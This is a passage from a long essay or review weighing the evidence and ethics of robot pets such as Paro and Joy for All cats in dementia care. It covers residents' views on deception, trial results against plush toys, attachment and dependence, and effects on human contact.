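Dora minded being misled, but others might not. The best evidence on what people with dementia think about deception comes from studies of carers' lies rather than studies of robots. Cox and colleagues also note that research has looked at attitudes to carers' lies much more than at attitudes to deception by assistive robots.

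For *Do people with dementia find lies and deception in dementia care acceptable?*, Day, James and colleagues (2011) interviewed people with dementia individually, then again to develop a theory of their views. The participants thought lies were acceptable if they were in the person's best interest. That depended on several things, including whether the person would be aware of the lie and why the carer was telling it.

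Carers and people with memory problems in the Irish focus groups expressed similar views. *Telling a 'good or white lie'* (Casey, Lynch and colleagues, 2019) describes their views more fully. The participants with memory problems lived at home, and some had not yet been diagnosed with dementia. A few rejected all lies at first. One said, "I don't care what the situation is, it's not acceptable". As the discussion went on, some of them came to accept a lie that spared someone distress. Another participant asked what good it would do to make a bereaved woman suffer when "she'll forget all about it again".

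Participants thought the acceptability of a lie depended largely on whether the person would notice, and that it was never acceptable to lie to someone who was likely to realise. One said that "at the stage that I'm at" they would want to be told about a death. Some worried that lies would damage their trust in carers, and the idea of being lied to made them feel more vulnerable and at risk of losing control. Participants were happier with carers changing the subject or distracting the person. They wanted carers to know the individual well and to consult the family if the person could no longer decide.

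These views would rule out some uses of robot pets. The focus groups accepted lies that relieve distress. Letting a frightened resident believe that a robot cat is alive might qualify, but giving one to a contented resident to liven up her afternoon wouldn't. The condition about noticing is also harder to meet with a robot than with a spoken lie, such as telling a resident that her husband is at work, because she can keep handling the robot and may feel its plastic ears when she is thinking more clearly.

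But these people were talking about deliberate lies, often about a death. They might mind much less if a carer said nothing while somebody enjoyed a toy cat. The researchers also found them through dementia organisations, and they were well enough to join a group discussion. When they said that a lie might be acceptable for someone with less awareness, they were mostly talking about other people or their future selves.

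### What older adults think about robots that deceive

Berridge, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Companion robots to mitigate loneliness among older adults*, did ask about robots. In June 2020 they sent an online survey to 2,434 volunteers in an American research panel, and analysed the answers of 825. The average age was 64. The survey asked people to imagine that they had dementia, and that their main supporter let them believe that an artificial companion was a real human. It then asked how comfortable they would be with this:

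| Answer | All ages | 65 and over | Under 65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very uncomfortable | 43.6% | 48.9% | 35.7% |
| Somewhat uncomfortable | 25.7% | 24.1% | 28.0% |
| Somewhat comfortable | 21.9% | 20.2% | 24.5% |
| Very comfortable | 8.8% | 6.9% | 11.8% |

About 69% were uncomfortable, rising to 73% of those aged 65 and over. Women were less comfortable than men, and people who were confident with computers were more comfortable than others. About a quarter of the sample reported memory problems. Their answers didn't differ clearly from everyone else's, and neither did those of people who had a parent with dementia.

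The survey asked about mistaking a robot that can hold a conversation for a human being. A person who makes that mistake might confide in the robot, rely on its advice, or think she has a friend who would come if she fell. Believing that a robot cat is real is a much smaller mistake. The survey is therefore weaker evidence against robot pets than against systems like the telephone voice that a French resident took for her grandson.

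The contrast with Bradwell and colleagues' gallery visitors is therefore hard to interpret. Most of those visitors, who were much younger, raised no ethical concerns about companion robots. People may object more to deception as they get closer to needing care, and Berridge and colleagues found that older respondents were less comfortable. But most of the gap could also be due to the questions, because the visitors had just handled robot animals and answered an open question about ethics, whereas the Americans answered a pointed question about a pretend human.

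The Americans were also unusual in some ways. About 95% were white, 42% had at least a master's degree, and none had joined the panel because of dementia. Many who left comments said they couldn't predict how they would feel, or that it would depend on their condition. Sixteen thought they would have no opinion or wouldn't care if they had dementia.

Berridge and colleagues want people with dementia to take part in this discussion, and Wang and colleagues want researchers to ask them about their own experience of robots. Many people with mild dementia could answer a direct question. A researcher could hand a woman a robot cat, explain what it is, and ask, "If you took this for a real cat one day, would you want us to tell you?" The researcher could then ask whether her answer would change if the cat could talk, or if she were frightened at the time. Asking again a year later, when she might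 be mistaking the robot for a real cat, would show whether her earlier answer still matched what she wanted.

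## How much the robots help, and whether a plush toy would do

A woman with mild dementia who is asked whether she would mind mistaking a robot cat for a real one might reasonably ask how much good the cat would do her. She might accept the mistake if the cat would spare her hours of fear, but she would have little reason to risk being fooled by one that purrs and turns its head if a stuffed cat would comfort her just as well.

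Most trials can't show whether a plush toy would work as well, because they compare a robot with ordinary care. A resident who gets a robot also gets something soft to hold, a break in a dull afternoon and often a friendly visitor, and any of these might cheer her up without the robot's lifelike behaviour. To find out what that behaviour adds, researchers need to give some residents the robot and others the same robot switched off.

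### Paro, the same seal switched off, and ordinary care

Moyle, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool to Improve Dementia Symptoms*, compared Paro with a plush toy and usual care among 415 residents of 28 care homes in Queensland, Australia. Nine homes got Paro, ten got a Paro with its robotic functions disabled as the plush toy, and nine continued with usual care. The residents were about 85 on average, and the three groups had very low average cognitive scores, between 6.5 and 8.3 out of 30.

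A research assistant handed each resident the seal or the toy three afternoons a week for ten weeks, gave the same scripted introduction each time, then left and came back 15 minutes later. In earlier studies of Paro, someone had led the sessions, which made it hard to tell whether the seal or that person's company had helped.

The researchers filmed residents for 15 minutes before a session and 15 minutes during it. Coders then timed how long each person looked at the object, talked, or showed pleasure, anger or agitation. Care staff separately rated each resident's agitation over the previous fortnight, on a questionnaire scored from 14 to 70. Here are the main results after ten weeks, with effect sizes for the statistically significant differences:

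| Outcome | Paro against toy | Paro against usual care | Toy against usual care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking at the object | More with Paro (0.61) | Not compared | Not compared |
| Talking | More with Paro (0.29) | Not compared | Not compared |
| Pleasure | No clear difference | More with Paro (0.20) | No clear difference |
| Blank or neutral expression | No clear difference | Less with Paro (0.18) | Less with toy (0.20) |
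| Agitation on film | No clear difference | Less with Paro (0.12) | No clear difference |
| Agitation rated by staff | No clear difference | No clear difference | No clear difference |

An effect size here is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. Moyle and colleagues count 0.2 as small, 0.6 as medium and 0.8 as large, so the 0.12 for agitation on film is tiny. If the scores followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen resident from the Paro homes would show a better change than one from the usual-care homes about 53% of the time, compared with 50% by chance alone. For looking at the object, the figure is about 67%.

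The 0.12 is an average, so Paro may still help a few people a lot. The figure also varied by week. Paro beat usual care on agitation recorded on video at week 1 (0.24) and week 10 (0.31), but not at week 5.

The staff ratings are harder to interpret. Many staff didn't fill in the questionnaire or left parts blank, and the researchers could report changes for only about half of the residents. Even a complete questionnaire might have missed a benefit, because it covered two weeks and a resident had the seal for only 90 minutes of that time. The films may show a real calm that ends soon after someone takes the seal away. Five weeks after the last session, the researchers found little sign of a lasting effect.

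Some of Paro's appeal was novelty. In the first week, residents with Paro showed much more pleasure than residents with the toy (0.59). By week 5 the difference was no longer clear, partly because pleasure had fallen in the Paro group and partly because it had risen in the toy group.

Residents with Paro also showed more anger than those with usual care at weeks 1 and 5 (0.20 and 0.26), and more than those with the toy at week 5 (0.22). In the films, the residents didn't seem angry with the seal itself. A small group got angry when, for example, Paro interrupted what they were doing, other residents kept handling it, or someone took it away. The researchers made dozens of comparisons, so a few results like these could be due to chance, but the explanations are plausible, and Moyle and colleagues call anger a possible adverse effect. In the same weeks, pleasure rose much more than anger did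 (0.78 and 0.60 against usual care), so on average the sessions still seem to have been pleasant.

### Whether the toy did as well

Moyle and colleagues conclude that a soft toy animal may work for homes with limited resources. That is sensible advice, but the trial doesn't show that the toy is as good as the robot, because there may be differences in mood or agitation too small for a trial of this size to detect.

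On the coders' measure of agitation, Paro's advantage was 3.33 over usual care and 1.28 over the toy. The 95% confidence interval for its advantage over the toy, roughly the range of true values that fit the data, was −1.66 to 4.21. The toy could therefore be better than Paro, or Paro's advantage over the toy could be larger than its estimated advantage over usual care. This means the robotics might account for all of the calming effect or none of it. The figures for pleasure have the same problem.

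The toy didn't clearly beat usual care on agitation or pleasure either. The trial therefore doesn't prove that a plush toy would do, since the evidence that the toy helped with these two outcomes is weaker than the evidence for Paro.

A bigger trial could settle this, but narrowing the interval for agitation to one point either side would take roughly 2,400 residents in the two groups, compared with 278 here. It would be cheaper to give each resident the same seal, switched on some days and off on others, and film both kinds of day.

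The look-alike toy had Paro's weight, fur and face, which may account for much of the comfort it gave. A light plush seal from a shop might work less well, and a plush cat might work better for someone who used to keep cats. Takayanagi and colleagues (2014) compared Paro with a stuffed lion among 30 Japanese residents. *Ageing society and the challenge for social robotics* reports that the residents talked more to Paro than to the lion. According to *Animal-assisted and robotic animal-assisted interventions within dementia care*, staff more often had to start the conversation when a resident had the lion. This fits the Australian finding on talking, but Paro differs from the lion in more than having motors, and the review rates the study's quality as low.

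### What the extra money buys

*The cost effectiveness of using PARO a therapeutic robotic seal* (2018) compared costs using the Australian trial. Over the ten weeks, Paro cost $50.47 more per resident than usual care, and the toy cost $37.26 more. The study estimated that averting each point of staff-rated agitation cost $13.01 with Paro and $12.85 with the toy, which made the toy marginally more cost-effective.

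These ratios imply that agitation was 3.9 points lower with Paro than with usual care, and 2.9 points lower with the toy. But neither difference was statistically significant, so the true reductions might be zero, and the cost per point means little. The study also concludes that both are cost-effective, because other researchers' estimates of the cost per point for group activities and sensory therapies are much higher. That conclusion holds only if Paro and the toy reduce agitation.

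The $13 cost difference between Paro and the toy is small, presumably because the study divided the price of each robot among many residents and sessions. A home that shares a Paro widely therefore has little financial reason to prefer the toy. A family buying a Paro for one person would pay the full price of about 8,000 Australian dollars.

### A Norwegian trial with nurses in the room

The reviews *Intelligent Robot Interventions for People With Dementia* (Fan, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) and *Care Robots as Emerging Health Technologies* (Kim and Jeon, 2026) both cover a trial that tested Paro under very different conditions. Jøranson and colleagues (2015) recruited 60 residents of Norwegian nursing homes. Half joined groups in which trained staff led half-hour sessions with Paro twice a week for 12 weeks. The others had their usual care.

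At follow-up, the Paro group had improved by 5.5 points more on an agitation scale (confidence interval 0.1 to 11.0) and by 3.9 points more on a depression scale (0.4 to 7.3). These results are more encouraging than the Australian ones, though the effect on agitation could be close to zero.

Facilitated sessions may work better. But the residents with Paro also spent an extra hour a week in a small group with a nurse, and the comparison group didn't. Nobody knows how the Paro residents would have done in the same sessions with a stuffed seal instead.

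### A robot cat and dog for each home

Bradwell, Edwards and colleagues tested the much cheaper Joy for All pets in eight care homes in Cornwall, England (*Implementing Affordable Socially Assistive Pet Robots in Care Homes*, 2022). Four homes each received a cat and a dog, to use however staff thought best, and four carried on as usual. Over four months, staff ratings of behavioural and psychological symptoms, on a scale from 0 to 120, fell by 9.6 points in the homes with robots and rose by 2.8 in the others. Depression, anxiety, apathy, delusions and elation all improved relative to the other homes. Agitation, communication and challenging behaviour showed no clear difference.

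Kim and Jeon convert the overall result into an effect size of 1.05, which is larger than anything in the Australian trial. There are two reasons to doubt that the true effect is so big. Staff did the ratings, and they knew whether their home had the robots. The analysis also treated the 63 residents as independent, although they lived in only eight homes, where a new manager or a bad month could have changed many scores at once.

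The trial also continued into the first months of the pandemic. Of the 83 residents who joined, 20 died before the four-month follow-up, 15 of them in the homes with robots. Eleven of those 15 deaths occurred in two nursing homes, so the imbalance may be unrelated to the pets, though the researchers were worried enough about infection to investigate. The deaths left only 26 people in the robot group, and the survivors may have differed from the residents who died.

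Bradwell and colleagues report that interest in the pets didn't fade over eight months, whereas Australian residents' pleasure in Paro fell by more than half in ten weeks. One possible reason is that staff in Cornwall could fetch the cat when a resident wanted it, instead of handing it over on a schedule. But the evidence of lasting interest comes from interviews and from calendars that staff filled in for only about a quarter of the days. The Cornwall study also had no plush toy group, so a stuffed cat might have done as well.

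### What the pooled trials add

Reviewers have tried to get a clearer answer by combining trials. In the meta-analysis *Pet robot intervention for people with dementia*, Leng, Liu and colleagues (2019) found that robot pets significantly eased behavioural and psychological symptoms, and recommended considering them as a useful tool. Fan and colleagues pooled 12 studies published up to early 2024. Kim and Jeon searched up to April 2026 and included 34 reports of randomised trials with 2,476 people, some of them children with autism or children in hospital. The table gives effect sizes from the last two reviews, with 95% confidence intervals. Positive numbers favour the robots.

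| Outcome | Fan and colleagues | Kim and Jeon | Certainty, according to Kim and Jeon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agitation | 0.36 (0.17 to 0.56) | 0.32 (−0.07 to 0.71) | Very low |
| Behavioural and psychological symptoms overall | 0.09 (−0.16 to 0.35) | 0.44 (0.03 to 0.84) | Low |
| Depression | 0.20 (−0.15 to 0.54) | 0.20 (−0.08 to 0.49) | Very low |
| Quality of life | 0.05 (−0.30 to 0.41) | 0.15 (−0.41 to 0.71) | Very low |

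The certainty ratings follow GRADE, a standard scheme with four levels from high to very low. Reviewers lower the rating when, for example, trials are at risk of bias, their results conflict or the range of possible effects is wide.

The two reviews give almost the same estimate of the effect on agitation. Fan and colleagues find it significant and Kim and Jeon do not, because Kim and Jeon use a more cautious method that gives wider intervals when there are few trials. The reviews also differ on symptoms overall, where only Kim and Jeon find a significant effect.

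The reviews pooled different measures of overall symptoms. Three of the six trials in Kim and Jeon's analysis contributed a scale that measures only agitation or anxiety, and the same three results appear again in their agitation figure, so their findings on overall symptoms and agitation are far from independent. Their text also credits the Norwegian agitation result to a Spanish trial at one point, and the Australian one to a trial in Hong Kong, so the details are worth checking against the original trials.

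Kim and Jeon acknowledge that their one significant result loses significance if any one of five of the six trials is left out. One of the five is an American trial of Paro by Petersen and colleagues (2017). A table in the trial's report seems to show anxiety and depression scores rising with Paro, but the conclusion describes a decrease in anxiety. Kim and Jeon assumed that the scores fell. Fan and colleagues' finding that robots reduce anxiety is based on only two trials with 102 people, and Petersen's is one of them.

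Kim and Jeon also calculate a prediction interval, which estimates the range of effects robots might have in a new setting. For symptoms overall, it runs from −0.42 to 1.30, or from a modest worsening to a very large improvement. They conclude that the evidence doesn't yet support routine use of care robots. *Effectiveness of Robot Care Intervention and Maintenance for People with Dementia* (2025) gives a more positive assessment and reports lasting benefits, but it emphasizes human-shaped robots.

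The most important result for people who hope robots will replace sedatives comes from an older meta-analysis by Ong and colleagues. *From Social Robotics to Ecological Cognitive Care* reports that they pooled 14 studies and found an effect of 0.50 on medication use, with an interval from 0.09 to 0.92, so the effect could be substantial or negligible. The studies included human-shaped robots and lifelike baby dolls as well as Paro.

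None of these pooled figures shows whether a plush toy would do as well. Fan and colleagues included only trials that compared robots with standard treatment, and for agitation Kim and Jeon used the Australian trial's comparison with usual care. The Japanese trial by Inoue and colleagues, in which carers stood back, had no toy group either. The Australian trial is still by far the best evidence on what the robotics add.

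### Who benefits most

The Australian researchers also reported that, among the 138 residents in the Paro group, those with less cognitive impairment and less agitation gained more (*Effectiveness of digital technologies to engage and support the wellbeing of people with dementia*). They recommended restricting Paro to people with low to moderate agitation.

This seems a weak reason to keep the robot from anyone. Residents who were very agitated at the start were usually still agitated after ten weeks, but that would probably have been true without Paro. The analysis left out the toy and usual-care groups, so it can't show who improved because of the robot. Residents' starting levels of agitation and impairment explained at most about 8% of the variation in how much they engaged with Paro or enjoyed it.

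Other evidence suggests that people with severe dementia benefit more. In the Norwegian trial, Paro had no clear effect on quality of life overall, but it did have an effect among residents with severe dementia, who also used less medication for mood and behaviour. *Quantitative Research on Digitalized Treatment Options for Older Adults With Mental Illness* (2025) also reports that Paro appeared to help more in advanced dementia. In Cornwall, the residents who used the pets averaged 33 on a 54-point scale of dementia severity, compared with 15 for those who didn't. Using a pet doesn't show that a resident benefited from it, though, and staff may have offered the pets more often to people with severe dementia.

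The evidence is currently strongest for care home residents with moderate to severe dementia and marked symptoms, in sessions led by trained staff. Kim and Jeon suggest sessions of 20 to 30 minutes, two or three times a week, for at least ten weeks. They rate the certainty of the evidence as low even for this use, and want more trials before care homes adopt it routinely. Only two of their 34 reports came from private homes or community settings, so there is much less evidence about people living at home.

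### What this means for the ethical argument

The clearest benefit of Paro's lifelike behaviour is that people look at it and talk more. Moyle and colleagues observed that residents were otherwise mostly sitting, lying down, asleep or walking about aimlessly. For someone with so little to do, a robot seal that holds her attention for 15 minutes is worth having. This is close to Sparrow and Sparrow's prediction that a robot would be about as good as an interesting view from the window. A resident can enjoy the robot in this way without any false belief, which is a good reason to offer a moving one to people who know what it is.

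The argument from comfort is weaker. On this view, a resident's mistake is acceptable in exchange for relief from fear or agitation. The average relief looks small, and nobody has shown that the robot's movement and sound contribute to it. If a frightened resident is likely to take a robot cat for a real one, her carers have no good evidence that it would calm her better switched on than off. It seems sensible to try a soft toy first, and then the robot if the toy doesn't help her. Small average benefits can still justify the robot if the mistake does her no harm, but even a modest harm could outweigh them.

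A plush toy doesn't fully prevent deception, since even a switched-off robot cat seems to have fooled one Swedish resident. But a silent toy can't bark at someone who feels she must answer, or cry as if hungry.

The trials suggest that residents with severe dementia are both the keenest users of the robots and the most likely to misunderstand what they are. A home that wants to avoid all deception may therefore have to withhold the robots from the group with the best evidence of benefit.

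The trials could also have tested Sparrow's claim that the most important benefits depend on a false belief, but their main measures were mood, behaviour and engagement, not what residents thought the robot was. Researchers could ask residents "What is this?" before each filmed session. If those who answered "a toy" or "a robot" calmed down as much as those who answered "a seal", Sparrow's claim would look false, at least for comfort visible on film. If only those who answered "a seal" calmed down, defenders of the robots would have to argue that the comfort justifies the deception.

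## Attachment, dependence and distress

In the Australian trial, residents had Paro for only 45 minutes a week, which is probably too little for most people to become very attached to it. A family that buys a robot cat can leave it with their mother day and night for years. If she grows fond of it, she may get much more comfort from it than the trials could measure, but she may also be much more upset when it breaks.

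### Telling attachment from dependence

Plenty of people are attached to an armchair or a wedding ring, and nobody worries about them. A resident who sleeps with a robot cat and wants it beside her at lunch may be attached to it in much the same way. She is dependent on it if the attachment disrupts her daily life, or if she is distressed when the cat isn't there. Staff could look for these signs:

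| | Attachment | Dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Meals and sleep | She eats and sleeps with the cat nearby | She misses meals or sleep because of it |
| Absence | She asks where it is and accepts the answer | She searches or cries for it |
| Company | She shows it to visitors | She turns away visitors she used to enjoy |
| Other residents | She has a favourite cat | She fights over it |

Staff would have to compare each sign with how the person behaved before having the robot pet. If a woman has always avoided the day room, the robot cat isn't the reason she avoids it now.

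Distress at the robot's absence is the hardest sign to interpret. People also get upset when they can't find their glasses, but that doesn't mean they would be better off without them. A resident's distress shows that the robot matters to her. It is a reason not to have given her the robot only if she was likely to lose it and the loss would hurt her more than the robot had helped.

The Irish staff whom Koh and colleagues interviewed took a similar view. Those who had used robot pets mostly described residents' attachments without disapproval, and saw a problem only when an attachment affected the resident's wellbeing, as it did in a few cases.

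### Looking after a robot that needs nothing

One Irish care professional described a resident who kept getting up to fetch milk from the kitchen for her robot pet. She couldn't walk there safely on her own, and she became irritated when staff stopped her. The care professional worried that the resident would fall, but didn't mention an actual fall.

This case suggests that a mistake about a robot pet can change what people do. The woman seems to have thought the robot was hungry, and she took a real risk to feed it. But a robot pet can also make someone safer. In Koh and colleagues' Australian study, a recreational officer described a resident who walked about constantly and had often fallen. With a robot cat or dog beside her on the couch, she rested, and two or three times she napped. A home that recorded only accidents involving robots would miss any falls the robots prevented.

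The robot's noises and movements can also upset people. For *Robot companion cats for people at home with dementia*, Pike, Picking and Cunningham (2021) offered Joy for All cats to 12 people living at home near a Welsh university. Some had been diagnosed with Alzheimer's disease, and others had symptoms their families took for dementia. The researchers interviewed participants and their families after two weeks and again after three months. One woman, who lived with her daughter, became anxious when her cat meowed and kept asking whether it was all right. Her daughter thought she didn't know what to do when it cried, so they turned the cat off. The woman still wanted it next to her on the sofa at all times, and her daughter said it was "like an anchor for her". Some participants were also upset when the cat rolled over, because they thought it was falling off their lap.

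The woman with the meowing cat was clearly attached to it, but she was upset by its meowing rather than its absence, because she took the noise for a request she couldn't meet. Persson and colleagues describe a school of research that treats such feelings as signs of an unmet need rather than symptoms of dementia. These researchers point out that being unable to do something can leave a person feeling clumsy and out of control. If they're right, sedating her or calling her agitated would have overlooked the cause of her distress, and turning the cat off was sensible.

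Cases like hers can look more numerous than they are because reviews repeat them. Wang and colleagues cite the Welsh study's account of a woman distressed by meowing, and *Impacts of Low-cost Robotic Pets for Older Adults and People With Dementia* describes what seems to be the same woman. The second review also reports other bad reactions. A robot's sounds disturbed one person with active psychosis, and a few people became agitated with their robot or tried to harm it. In one study, staff attributed a participant's reaction to a recent change in medication.

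### Possessiveness and jealousy

Another Irish resident became so possessive of her robot pet that she wouldn't let anyone else have it. A couple of other women thought it was real and wanted to hold it too, so the home was trying to get more. Something similar could easily have happened in a 2020 Swedish study by Thunberg and colleagues, where, according to Wang and colleagues, three women "adopted" a Joy for All cat on the same day, believing it was their own.

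It's debatable whether possessiveness is a sign of dependence. A woman who believes that a cat is hers has a good reason not to hand it to someone she barely knows, and people without dementia don't usually share their pets either. The conflict seems to come from a shortage of robots at least as much as from her attachment. Many of the Irish staff thought each resident should have their own robot, to prevent jealousy and avoid spreading infections.

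A robot's price affects how much conflict it causes. A home can settle a quarrel over a Joy for All cat by buying another one. Few homes could afford a second Paro, which costs about 50 times as much, so residents usually have to share one.

### A resident who withdrew with Paro

The most detailed account of a resident withdrawing with a robot comes from James Wright, who did 18 months of fieldwork in Japan between 2016 and 2020, partly in a care home he calls Sakura. *Can 'Robots Won't Save Japan' Save Robotics?* (Hundt, 2024), a review of Wright's book, describes Ito, a resident with dementia who was fond of animals and formed a strong bond with Paro. She spent a great deal of time with it, wanted to eat with it, took it back to her room to be alone, and spoke to people less often. The review doesn't report that she refused to eat or sleep without Paro, which would have been much stronger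 evidence of dependence.

Some staff thought Paro was "really good for Ito" because it stimulated her. Others felt uneasy watching them together and worried that the robot was making her dementia worse by encouraging her to retreat into her room and her own world.

Hundt thinks the worried staff may have misread her. Lights and background noise can overwhelm people with dementia, and some care home residents have undiagnosed autism. Stroking Paro in a quiet room could be a relief for such a resident, and wanting to be with Paro gives her an acceptable reason to leave a noisy room. If staff took the robot away and pressed her to socialise, they would remove that relief and override her choice. Hundt accepts that this may not be true of any particular resident in the book.

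This is speculation, but so was the belief that Paro was making Ito's dementia worse. Dementia often makes people withdraw, so Ito might have talked less that year even without the robot. To find out, staff could have made the day room quieter for a few afternoons and watched whether she stayed. They could also have brought familiar people to her room and seen whether she enjoyed their company with Paro on her lap. If she had turned away people she had always liked, the worried staff would have had a much better case.

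### When somebody takes the robot away

In the clearest recorded case of distress at a robot's absence, a resident screamed and went looking for a robot dog after someone took it away to clean it and change its battery. Wang and colleagues report this in the same Swedish study in which the three women adopted a cat. Homes cannot avoid taking robots away, because a robot that people hug and kiss needs regular cleaning. Staff elsewhere in Sweden secretly swapped a woman's robot dog for an identical one, which spared her the separation but meant deceiving her again.

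Some residents in the Australian trial got angry when a research assistant took Paro back. In *Using a therapeutic companion robot for dementia symptoms in long-term care*, Moyle, Jones and colleagues (2019) looked more closely at videos of five residents from the Paro group. One of the three main issues they discuss is "the ethics of giving and retrieving PARO". Another is that the same person can respond differently on different occasions, so a resident who hands the seal back happily one day may not do so another day.

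A few staff and managers at Irish care homes told Koh and colleagues that their homes had gradually stopped using a robot pet with residents whose attachment to it was affecting their daily routines. This took effort, and the care team had to discuss it and decide together. Gradual withdrawal seems kinder than sudden removal, but a study would need to compare the two to confirm this.

When a study that lends people robots ends, taking the robots back may distress them. Pike and colleagues therefore let everyone who had accepted a robot cat keep it. They knew that participants might see the cat as a gift and speak more kindly of it, but thought that avoiding distress mattered more. The robots also stayed in the Australian care home that Koh and colleagues studied. One resident's relative had been ready to protest if they were removed, asking how anyone could "give something that changes" a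 resident and then take it away.

Leaving the robots was surely right, but it meant these researchers never saw how people would have reacted to losing one. The researchers most worried about this harm are therefore among the least likely to record it.

Robots also break. Staff in the Australian home worried about how long the Joy for All pets would last and how a breakdown would affect residents. A home can prepare by keeping an identical spare, while someone still makes that model. The toy company Hasbro developed the cat, and Ageless Innovation, a specialist firm, has produced it since 2018. If no firm had taken over production, replacements would have become harder to find each year.

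A spare works less well for a robot that adapts to its owner, as Paro and Aibo do. The new one would have to learn from scratch, and a resident might well notice that her seal no longer responded to its name. Manufacturers add this adaptability to encourage a bond, but it also makes the robot harder to replace.

### An attempt to measure attachment

van Maris, Zook and colleagues (2020), in *Designing Ethical Social Robots*, tried to measure attachment directly, though not in people with dementia. They analysed data from 14 people aged 61 to 90 who lived independently in two English retirement villages. None had reported dementia, and the researchers had left out two others who scored low on a cognitive test. The robot was the humanoid Pepper. In eight sessions over four weeks, it gave each participant short talks on the wonders of the ancient and modern worlds. For ten participants, Pepper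 displayed emotions in half of the sessions, for example by raising its chin and the pitch of its voice to seem happy. The other four met only a neutral version.

No established questionnaire existed for attachment to robots, so the researchers adapted one about attachment to consumer products. Five participants scored low, seven medium and two high. The researchers had expected attachment to grow over the four weeks, but it didn't. The two high scorers had already scored high after four sessions, and still did at a final meeting without the robot.

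van Maris and colleagues suggest that older adults may not be distressed if a robot like this breaks or goes away. This is weak reassurance for dementia care. The sessions lasted 5 to 8 minutes, so each participant spent about an hour at most with Pepper, and nearly all of them had a partner and said they weren't lonely. A widow with dementia who has a robot cat in her bed every night is in a very different position.

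The questionnaire may also have failed to measure what matters. Four participants said they would miss Pepper, and two of them had scored low on attachment. They may have expected to miss the visits and the novelty more than the robot. (The paper's discussion says 36% would miss Pepper, which would be five people rather than four.)

Three participants, including the two who were highly attached, said that Pepper was emotionally deceptive. All three thought the deception was acceptable, because otherwise the robot would have seemed too much like a machine. So people may become attached to a robot even if they know that it has no feelings, in which case telling residents the truth wouldn't prevent dependence. But this evidence comes from only three people, and they answered only after the researchers had explained what they meant by deception, so they may not have thought about it during the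 sessions.

### How common the harm is

These cases show that robot pets can cause harm, but not how often. Most come from interviews with staff or relatives, and people tend to remember distressing reactions better than uneventful ones. Yet only seven of the Irish interviewees had used a robot pet, and their interviews included reports of a fall risk, a possessive resident and a disrupted routine. That is a lot of trouble for so few users to report, even if some of the reports were about the same person.

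However, many people never become attached. *How do “robopets” impact the health and well‐being of residents*, a systematic review, notes that some residents found the robots boring. Four of the 12 people in the Welsh study rejected the cat. One of them found it so "spooky" that someone had to hide its box. Dependence is probably a risk for a minority, who are likely to overlap with the people who get the most comfort.

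Studies that report no harm offer little reassurance. Suppose that one in ten residents becomes dependent on a robot cat, but staff notice and report only one in five of these cases. Each resident then has a 2% chance of being recorded as harmed, and a study of 30 residents has about a 55% chance of reporting no harm. If the researchers identified every case, that chance would fall to about 4%. These rates are invented, but dependence was not among the trials' main measures, so they quite likely missed some cases.

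The Australian trial offers a little indirect evidence. Its researchers checked on residents again five weeks after the last session and found little change. If losing Paro had upset a large share of residents for weeks, their average mood or agitation would probably have got worse. But the average might barely change even if two or three residents were very unhappy, and residents had spent too little time with Paro for this to be a good test of how people react to losing a constant companion.

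Better evidence wouldn't be expensive to collect. The trial planned 30 sessions for each of the 138 residents in the Paro group, so research assistants would have taken the seal back around 4,000 times. If they had recorded whether the resident let go willingly each time, and how long any distress lasted, we would have a good estimate of how often short separations upset people. For robots that stay with one person, staff could record the same things whenever they take the robot away for cleaning, along with any changes in the person's meals, sleep and visits since the robot arrived.

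### The need behind the attachment

Defenders of robot pets can reply that people become attached to them because the robots give them something they lack. Writers on doll therapy defend attachment to dolls in the same way. The daughter of one Australian resident with a robot dog told Koh and colleagues, "She had a need, that dog was meeting it". She said her mother had spent years mostly in her own room, occasionally trying the common areas for a week before losing interest. After getting the dog, her mother kept coming out for months and, for the first time, thought of the place as home.

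Pike and colleagues describe a Welsh woman in supported housing whose condition had been getting worse. A clinical assessment had suggested that she might have to move to residential care. After she had spent several weeks with a robot cat, a clinician found her so much better that she could stay where she was. The woman's granddaughter said the cat had given her a purpose. We can't be sure that the cat was responsible, since people with dementia have better and worse spells and the study had no comparison group. But if it was, few people would say she had become too attached to it.

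These are good reasons not to treat attachment as a problem in itself, but they also make losing a robot more serious. The Welsh woman's carers got her out of bed by telling her that the cat was waiting. If the cat breaks, she may lose her routine as well as her companion, and she could face residential care again. Anyone who thinks robot pets meet a real need should therefore be especially reluctant to lend one to a resident for six weeks, and should want a plan for replacing or withdrawing it before the resident receives it.

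On the present evidence, the risk of dependence doesn't seem a good enough reason to keep robot pets from people who enjoy them. Most of the recorded harms were fairly mild, and staff or families could deal with them by turning off a sound or buying another robot cat. Falls are a more serious risk, and a resident who can't walk safely but keeps getting up to feed her robot may well be better off without it.

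Some cases are harder to judge because nobody knows what need the robot is meeting. *The Usability and Impact of a Low-Cost Pet Robot for Older Adults*, an analysis of customer reviews of the Joy for All cat, quotes someone whose mother had stopped looking for her children at night since getting the cat. If she used to search because she was frightened and wanted something to look after, the cat may be what she needed. If she was missing her children, she may need them to visit more often, and they are less likely to realise this now that she has stopped searching.

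## Whether robots replace human contact and care

Nobody reported whether that woman's children visited as often after she stopped looking for them. Studies of robot pets seldom follow relatives. They more often measure how much residents talk while the robot is in the room. But a robot could also change how staff spend their shifts, and managers could cut staff because of it. Residents could talk more and still lose care from staff. For example, a robot seal might get residents chatting every day after lunch in a home that has just cut a carer from the evening shift.

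### How much residents talk to other people

Wada and Shibata left a Paro in an open area of a care home and used videos and interviews to study its effect on 12 of the residents. Sharkey and Wood report that the residents interacted with each other more. *Effects of Assistive Robot Behavior on Impressions of Patient Psychological Attributes* mentions that Paro made the residents' social network denser in a care home, a finding probably from the same study. Density is the share of possible pairs who interact. Twelve people make 66 pairs, so each new acquaintance adds about 1.5 percentage points.

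This is encouraging, but residents can also get to know each other without a robot. Sharkey and Wood note that other researchers have questioned the objectivity of the early studies because Shibata invented Paro. They also repeat his story of a woman with mid-stage dementia who hadn't spoken for over a year. She joined some residents around a table with Paro, began stroking it, and talked about the farm where she grew up.

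Kidd, Taggart and Turkle made a better comparison in 2006. They studied group sessions for 23 residents of two nursing homes over several months, comparing an active Paro with a switched-off one and with no Paro. They concluded that the active robot increased social interaction. Sherry Turkle, the third author, is one of the best-known critics of robot companions.

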